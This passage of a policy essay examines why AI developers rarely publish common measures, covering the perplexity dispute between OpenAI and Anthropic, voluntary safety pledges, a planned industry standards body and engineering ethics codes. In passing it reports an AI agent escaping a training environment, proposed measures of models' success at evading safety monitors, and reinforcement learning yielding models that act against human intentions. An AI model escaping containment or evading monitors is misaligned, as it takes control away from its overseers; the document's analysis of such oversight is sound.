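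Vendors can also choose how much to publish. A vendor facing a penalty for silence could publish a single flattering score, or a sentence saying that it checks for bias, unless the rule also specified the method and someone checked the result. A vendor with excellent results might want to publish anyway, and buyers could then start to treat a rival's silence as a bad sign, but only if they had figures they could compare. The lack of a common measure is therefore one reason vendors gain little from publishing.

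There is some evidence that companies see drawbacks like those in the example. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing internal measurements "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Reuel and colleagues' interviewees mentioned the fear of looking bad. The evidence that companies fear lawsuits is weaker. A vendor that publishes a high rejection rate for people with career gaps helps anyone who wants to sue it, but a developer's energy figures carry much less of that risk, and developers often leave those out too.

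### What ethics staff could change

The best evidence on whether companies favor speed over testing comes from studies of the people they hired to put ethical principles into practice. Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and interviewed 25. Of these, 21 had experience in responsible AI and four worked in machine learning without that focus. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

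The ethics staff found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle. But the companies organised their work around product launches, so a concern that might delay a launch could easily go unaddressed. Managers rewarded measurable results, and harms that were prevented are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on, since they had little formal authority and relied on persuasion. People who raised problems took a personal risk, which was particularly damaging for staff from marginalised backgrounds.

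Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States from eight companies. Half of the interviewees worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell to businesses. They had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because fixes often interfere with a product team's work and measurement rarely does. At one company with well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before release was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

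Two arguments did persuade product teams: that regulation required a change or soon would, and that the change would improve the product. Problems that fitted neither argument rarely got priority. Several of the study's interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs. At one company, after a senior ethics employee was laid off, a volunteer informally took on some of the work.

Both studies rely mainly on the accounts of ethics staff, and a product manager might describe the same meetings differently. The studies also cover 2022 and 2023, when many of these teams were new. Reuel and colleagues' smaller set of interviews, published in 2025, suggests that the pattern continued, since evaluations still tended to go ahead when they helped sell a product or a regulator insisted on them. Ethics staff in this position can design a good measure, but they can't commit their company to publishing the results.

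Competition doesn't rule out every safety measure that causes delay. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks in November. Both delays concerned loss of control over advanced AI, a danger that the companies' leaders discuss constantly, and a six-week delay over career gaps is much harder to imagine.

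### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about a common measure of a model's ability. It doesn't measure the model's effects on people, but the argument is a good test of how easily two rivals can agree on a number when both say they want one.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen before. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which they call pretraining loss:

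loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on this kind of prediction, so a measure based on it could give developers a shared benchmark no matter how much of the development work AI takes over. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to work less well as the models improve.

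OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Outsiders could not have seen this acceleration without the figures, which is a good argument for publishing them. However, the sample of test text was small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

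Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin, they argue that cautious developers will fall behind without shared rules. This is the two-vendor problem on a larger scale. They offer a candidate for the method, one of the four parts of a common measure, but they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

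Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, and says loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One drawback of loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Faisal reports the figures that Kaplan used. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

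| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Loss also failed to track capability in Anthropic's models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

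The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. A limit on pretraining might also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic says that flaws in some of its reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

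The two companies' curves can't be compared directly either, because each company used its own text and its own tokens. Suppose two models predict the same sentence equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 12 for each. If one company's software splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other's splits it into 16, the losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this, but both companies would still need to test on the same text, which neither had used in training.

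Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared models whose developers have published their weights. Among those with the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity that developers kept to could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over, since companies would put more effort into other methods once a cap was in place.

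Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence that loss alone is a poor guide to ability. But Pachocki had proposed "other measurements" from the start, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Kaplan would add three: the ability of the finished model, its success at evading safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal writes that independent auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants at least as much attention given to how much of the development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Each added measurement makes the framework more accurate but is also one more thing the companies have to agree on.

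Two companies that both favour sharing and have highly skilled technical staff published loss figures within two weeks of each other that nobody can put on one scale. Agreement on measures of a hiring tool will probably be harder, because a computer can calculate loss exactly, while those measures also depend on recruiters' judgment.

### Whether competition law stands in the way

Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they make, because customers usually lose when they do. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a waiver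 from American antitrust law, and adds that developers have nobody in Europe to ask for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had by then been working together on safety for several weeks, so antitrust risk had not stopped them from talking. That risk better explains why there are no binding limits. Agreeing to train weaker models, or to release them later, restricts what customers can buy, whereas having every CV vendor publish the same four counts for each group would give buyers more to compare without restricting any product. Rivals would have to avoid sharing prices or plans in the process, but antitrust law doesn't seem to be a good reason for the lack of common reporting on effects.

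### Whether a common framework would be premature or favour large firms

Some people think developers are right not to have settled on one framework yet, and the history of perplexity supports them. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If developers had adopted perplexity as their only measure in 2023, they would have seen almost no progress while reinforcement learning was making models far more capable. Similarly, if a standard had measured bias by accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, developers could have met it by improving their models' reasoning.

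Waiting also has drawbacks. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says of proposals to control the speed of AI development that "no one knows what that means", and concludes that people should work out the details now because otherwise policymakers will turn to a flawed version later. Developers could start with the parts of a framework that are least likely to go out of date, by publishing counts, sample sizes and test conditions for an agreed set of effects. They could leave the thresholds until later and revise the rules on a fixed schedule. Revisions make years harder to compare, as they have with Canada's questionnaire, but figures whose shared definitions change every few years are still more useful than figures that each company defines for itself.

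The other objection is that a common standard would protect the largest firms. Suppose a full assessment costs $200,000 a year. That is 2% of revenue for a vendor with sales of $10 million and 0.002% for one with $10 billion. Large firms can also send staff to every drafting meeting. Ioannou writes in an article for London Business School that companies which engaged early with environmental reporting helped to shape the rules to suit commercial realities, and gives this as a reason for AI companies to begin now. A small competitor or a rejected applicant might see the same history as a warning. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident reporting, and a company that proposes the measurements has a good chance of getting ones it already knows how to meet.

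How much a common standard protects the leading companies depends on the kind of standard. A limit on AI systems' abilities would bind the leaders first and give the others time to catch up, so it would be a poor way for leaders to protect their position. But if passing the limit required expensive evidence of safety, the leaders would probably be able to afford it first. Reporting requirements burden small firms more, but size alone doesn't determine how much a company discloses, since Writer and AI21 Labs disclose much more than Google in the transparency index despite being far smaller.

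Exempting small companies based on headcount would work badly for hiring tools, because it would exempt a small vendor even if its scoring scheme shut people out of a whole trade. It would be better to base the duty on how many people a system affects. A public body could also pay for the expensive part, a shared set of test applications that recruiters have already judged against a written definition of "qualified". Each small vendor would then only have to run its tool on them.

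## Company codes, joint pledges and industry self-regulation

A company can promise to publish its results before it is required to. AI developers have made many promises about how they will build and test their systems, some in their own policies and some jointly with rivals or governments. Six questions help an outsider judge how far to rely on such a promise. For each question, the table gives invented examples of a weak and a strong answer from the CV tool's vendor.

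| Question | A weak promise | A strong promise |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | "We are committed to fair hiring" | "We will publish how many qualified and unqualified people from each group we shortlist and reject" |
| Is it dated? | "As our methods mature" | "By 31 March each year" |
| Is it measurable? | "We take bias seriously" | "We will test at least 300 qualified applicants from each group" |
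| Does an outsider check it? | "Our ethics team reviews the results" | "An auditor chosen by our customers rereads a sample of the CVs" |
| Is it costly to drop? | Nothing happens if the vendor publishes nothing | Customers can cancel and get the year's fee back |
| Is it hard to rewrite? | The vendor can edit its website at any time | The promise is in each contract, and changing it needs the customer's consent |

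A promise can pass all six tests and still be useless. For example, the vendor could promise to publish the average length of the CVs it receives, with an auditor to check that it does and a refund if it doesn't. So it makes sense to ask first whether the promise concerns an effect that matters to anyone.

Whether a company keeps a promise often depends on which choice leaves it better off. In the earlier example of two vendors, each gained 2 by staying silent while its rival published. If breaking a promise to publish brings bad headlines that reduce the vendor's payoff by 1, it still does better by breaking the promise (9) than by keeping it (8). A company that can rewrite its promise can stay silent without breaking it.

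### What companies did about their 2023 pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and research risks to society. The fact sheet announcing the pledges, the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, called them "a critical step" and said the administration was developing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The pledges remained after the government rescinded that order.

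In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept their pledges. They turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

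The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it lists fit the lower figure.) The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

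The results for single indicators show what companies find easy to do, or at least easy to publish.

| What the company undertook to do | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
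| Red-team for all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety team real power or resources | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they also do in their advertising. All 16 got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. The pledge to label AI-generated pictures and sound had the highest average score, 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%.

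A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well without describing how, and apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. The scores also can't show that the pledges changed anything. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but the members may have been doing more of these things before they signed.

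The pledges were especially vague on social effects. One had "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination" in its title, yet the four indicators the researchers could draw from its text concern trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. A company could satisfy all four without testing whether its model treats job applicants fairly. A separate indicator on reporting societal risks comes closer, but it doesn't specify a test either. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there.

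The July version also covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, so it applied to none that customers could already use. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show compliance, fit each company's place in the supply chain, and require each company to report on its progress, for example after six months. Such a pledge would meet the first four tests in the table, but a company could still drop it with few consequences.

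### How developers have rewritten their own frameworks

Sixteen companies signed another pledge at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, they agreed to publish outlines of how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. They also agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. Each company largely decides what counts as sufficient and sets its limits in its own safety framework.

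Most of these frameworks consist of conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, then tests new models for it and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 went further by committing the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, and to wait until the safeguards caught up, whatever its rivals were doing.

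Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The third version of its policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the leading models. The company also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some reports. The new policy contributes more disclosure to a common measure, but its threshold is weaker.

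Critics did not accept the exchange. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against. The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

Anthropic's argument is another instance of the two-vendor problem and has some merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company has most reason to rewrite the promise. Anthropic can still choose to delay, as it did for six weeks in November, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a published rule.

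In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly. The revision also removed persuasion, such as the mass production of political propaganda, from the dangers the framework tracks and left it to OpenAI's other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar danger, "harmful manipulation", to its own framework. Neither company needed anyone's permission to make these changes.

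### The September 2026 accord

A joint promise should be harder to rewrite, because no single company controls the text. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump. Later reports list SpaceX, which owns xAI, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign this one.

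Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four parts as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. In Duball's account, the controls should track a model's capabilities and its alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. Staff who oversee models should have enough power to stop them from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators should assess the company, and an independent committee of its board should review internal reports on how well the controls work.

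The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). They seem to have little reason to do so, because a company that exposes a rival's failure invites the rival to do the same, and the accord gives companies no right to inspect anything.

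Reactions to the accord depended partly on what people thought the alternative was. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it a positive step in many ways but said it left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", much as the White House had said of the 2023 pledges.

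Unlike those pledges, this accord soon had dates, which the White House published on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
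| Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | January 2027 |

By February, six companies should be able to tell anyone who asks who their auditor is, which is a real improvement on 2023. But a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The minimum standards are internal to each company, so all six could be different. The companies agreed only to "aim" to meet the commitment on a board committee.

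The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, negotiated these dates. When it started work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the December deadlines as binding but says nobody knows what, if anything, happens to a company that misses one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary.

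The reported terms concern what a model can do, whether it obeys its developer and whether it breaks into computers. The four commitments and the list of deadlines don't cover social effects, including discrimination, privacy, jobs, energy and the pay of data workers. The developer of the model inside the CV tool could meet every deadline without checking how the model scores a career gap.

### Social effects without deadlines

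On 4 December, a day after the White House published its dates, many of the same companies gathered at Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles on AI, which do mention social effects. King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds policy conferences, ran the confidential talks that followed. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes the principles as a call for AI to serve people and the environment and create opportunities in work and education, and for its benefits and burdens to be shared fairly. The participants included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

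The foundation says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, and LaCasse writes that it is unclear whether the ten principles bind anyone. Under the principles, humans should also keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). An employer could reasonably claim that rejecting one CV isn't such a decision, but an applicant whom 30 employers have rejected could just as reasonably disagree.

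John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said engineers now had to put them into practice by being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing and monitoring the system.

The American accord from December includes dates but does not cover social effects. The British principles from the same month do cover them, but without dates. The table lists both documents alongside the earlier promises.

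| Promise | Specific? | Dated? | Measurable? | Outside check? | Costly to drop? | Hard to rewrite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House pledges | In places | No | Only once researchers had written indicators | None built in | Bad publicity | The scope changed within two months |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Mostly | Tied to a model's abilities instead | Partly, by the company's own tests | Limited | Bad publicity | No |
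| September 2026 accord | In places | Yes, since December | Hiring an auditor is, a model's safety isn't yet | Yes, by an auditor the company hires | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dumfries House Principles | No | No | No | No | Bad publicity at most | Unknown |

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a stronger measure, a US-led body that would vet the most advanced models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-run self-regulatory organisation that sets and enforces rules for American brokerage firms.

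Expertise is the main argument for such a body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Hassabis as writing that testing should be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Testing also needs excellent engineers and a lot of computing power, so Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, agrees that the government is badly equipped for the task. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) describes existing government systems as unsuited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging the developers' safeguards.

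OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. A week later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. He also called for national and international standards. A shared body could reduce the competitive disadvantage of a delay by imposing it on rivals too, provided that they are members.

The companies had first wanted the government involved. In July the Trump administration was considering its own independent regulator, with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the three companies decided to go ahead alone. They hope to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to a report by The Information cited in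 Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). They had not announced a launch by 6 December.

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that the planned Authority would focus on tests and audits instead of general ethical guidelines. It would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and turn developers' earlier voluntary promises into detailed standards. The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself, as a centre in the US Department of Commerce now does.

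If it succeeded, the Authority could supply a method and a checker for severe risks, and perhaps a threshold. Its rules on incidents might also help with social effects, depending on how it defines "incident". The definition would surely cover an AI agent that hacks a website, but probably not a model that quietly lowers the scores of people with career gaps, unless someone on the drafting committee asked to include such cases.

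### What gives FINRA its force

FINRA can fine a brokerage firm, suspend it or expel it, and members obey because they have no good alternative. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended, requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

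| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Securities Exchange Act | None |
| Compulsory membership | Yes, for nearly all firms that deal with the public | No |
| Supervising regulator | The SEC | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Funding | Mostly fees and other payments from the industry | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal |

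The plan's Authority would therefore be funded like FINRA but would have none of the three things that give FINRA its power. Suppose the Authority told a member to hold back a model for three months. The member could comply while its rivals released theirs, or it could resign. Resigning would end only its membership, whereas a brokerage firm that resigns from FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public.

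The founders could try other ways to press developers to join. Large customers or insurers might insist on membership. Google could refuse to rent computing power to non-members, but an agreement among the three companies to shut them out is the kind of conduct that competition law forbids.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his blog post, which accepts that AI needs guardrails and adds, "The dispute is over who writes them". Cohere has an interest in the matter, since it competes with all three companies and scored only 43% on the 2023 pledges, but the objection still deserves an answer. Three companies that write the tests, certify the auditors and choose the chief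 executive could easily produce a standard that suits their own methods, even if nobody intended to exclude Cohere. Open membership, votes for smaller firms, seats for people affected by AI systems and a regulator with the power to reject rules would all reduce that danger.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's record supports this. In 2009 a committee of its board found that FINRA had missed several chances to investigate Allen Stanford, who was running a fraud worth about $7 billion, even though a statute, compulsory membership and the SEC were all in place. Bill Gates, who has said self-regulation is not enough, asked Congress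 on 4 December for a standalone AI regulator.

Congress could give the Authority the legal force it lacks, but this would raise a constitutional problem that Frazier examines. American courts limit how far the government can hand its powers to a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with power to block a release would probably need similar supervision. A purely private club avoids the problem only because it has no public power to misuse. The Authority would therefore need more government oversight as its power over developers grew, but its founders now plan to do without that oversight.

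The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, when the industry and the administration seemed close to agreement, argued that design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator worked. One choice that has received little attention is whether to regulate people as well as companies. Brokers must pass FINRA's exams before they can sell securities, and FINRA can bar them from the trade for life. The plan reported by 金融界 would have the Authority set qualifications for the auditors who examine a model, but it includes none for the engineers who build it.

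## Professional codes and licences

Nobody needs a licence to build an AI system, but engineers can join a professional association and promise to follow its code of ethics. The best-known codes in computing come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the engineering association IEEE, and BCS, the UK's Chartered Institute for IT. An employer can't rewrite these codes the way it can rewrite its own policy. An engineer at the CV tool's vendor may belong to all three associations or to none.

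### What the codes ask of a developer

Suppose this engineer finds that the tool rejects 30% of qualified applicants with a career gap and 10% of those without one, and that the managers want to release it anyway.

The ACM (2018) code offers the most guidance. Members must report signs of risks of harm, and may have to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. They must evaluate the impacts of systems thoroughly and take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess it often or not deploy it. They may break confidentiality to give the appropriate authorities evidence that someone has violated the law or the code. In a statement on algorithms, ACM (2022) added that AI developers should carry out extensive impact assessments before deployment.

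One clause in ACM's code is directly relevant to the lack of a common measure. It covers systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, which might include a CV-screening tool used by several hundred employers. If appropriate standards of care don't exist for such a system, computing professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed". But the duty falls on the profession in general, so it's hard to say who has broken it if no one develops the standards.

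IEEE members agree to put the public's safety, health and welfare first and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public". Whether an unfair rejection endangers anyone is open to argument. BCS (2022) forbids members to discriminate in their professional activities or to withhold information about how a product performs. The second rule exempts members who are lawfully bound by confidentiality. Many employment contracts impose that duty, so the exemption could cover much of what an engineer knows.

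The codes contain little about AI. The IEEE code mentions "intelligent systems" only as something members should help the public understand. The BCS code has no clause on AI, although BCS has a working group to review the code every year. The Institution of Civil Engineers has gone further and overhauled its code in April, partly because its members now have to deal with AI (ICE, 2026). *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* (Wolf, 2024) reports that ACM's ethics committee has been exploring its code's role in AI ethics and whether the code could apply to non-members.

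None of the three computing codes gives a test or a limit, so an engineer can't tell from them whether a difference of 20 percentage points is a breach.

### How the associations handle complaints

| | ACM | IEEE | BCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the code binds | Members | Members | Members, whatever their role or country |
| Time limit for complaints | Usually 180 days | Usually five years | None in the code |
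| Work done for an employer | ACM may decline a case if another organisation has a more substantial interest | IEEE doesn't examine matters involving members' employers | The code covers the member's conduct but not the employer's business |
| Heaviest sanction | Expulsion | Termination of membership | Expulsion |

The ACM column describes the 2022 procedure, which ACM has since revised. In 2022, the chair of the ethics committee decided whether to pursue a complaint. If the case went to a full hearing, a sanction needed votes from three-quarters of all ACM council members. Lighter penalties included a letter of admonishment and a ban from conferences. A member who wants to appeal now has 30 days to write to a separate committee, and ACM expects the appeal to contain something new.

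IEEE requires a complaint to have a clear connection to its own policies, operations or interests, and membership alone doesn't give it jurisdiction, according to its *What to Know Before Submitting a Report*. It advises members worried about an employer to seek legal advice or talk to the employer. So if an IEEE member at the vendor hid the tool's test results, IEEE would probably refuse to hear the complaint, even though the member had apparently breached its code.

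The only detailed figures on cases concern academic publishing. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* counts 376 complaints under its publication policies from 2017 to 2025, of which ACM had resolved 183 and upheld 115. Of the 82 complaints in the final year, 62 were about authorship, including plagiarism. For complaints under the code itself, Wolf mentions "dozens of meetings" in a year but gives no number of cases, and the same committee also handles harassment at ACM events.

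Other associations disclose individual disciplinary cases. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension, and the IET, a British engineering institution, names members it expels. An article in *Communications of the ACM* acknowledges that some people think ACM should disclose more too. There seems to be no public record of any of the three associations disciplining a member over an AI system's effects on people.

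ACM mainly hoped that its code would influence the industry's "ethical ambience"; discipline was never the main purpose. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, described a mild response to violations: "We'll talk to you about it." The aim is reasonable, but achieving it depends on whether people who have read the code behave differently.

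### An experiment on the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random (29 students and 49 professionals), learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

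All participants then responded to 11 scenarios, seven drawn from posts on a programmers' forum and four from an earlier study of business students. The topics included the collection of users' data, honesty to customers and the duty to report problems. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an emissions test. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 43% were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. The result was the same when the researchers left out two students who apparently hadn't looked at the code properly.

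The experiment is good evidence that showing developers a code doesn't have a very large effect on what they say they would do, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. With groups of 49 and 56, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the code changed the answers of about one professional in four or more. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first option, against 50% without it, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests.

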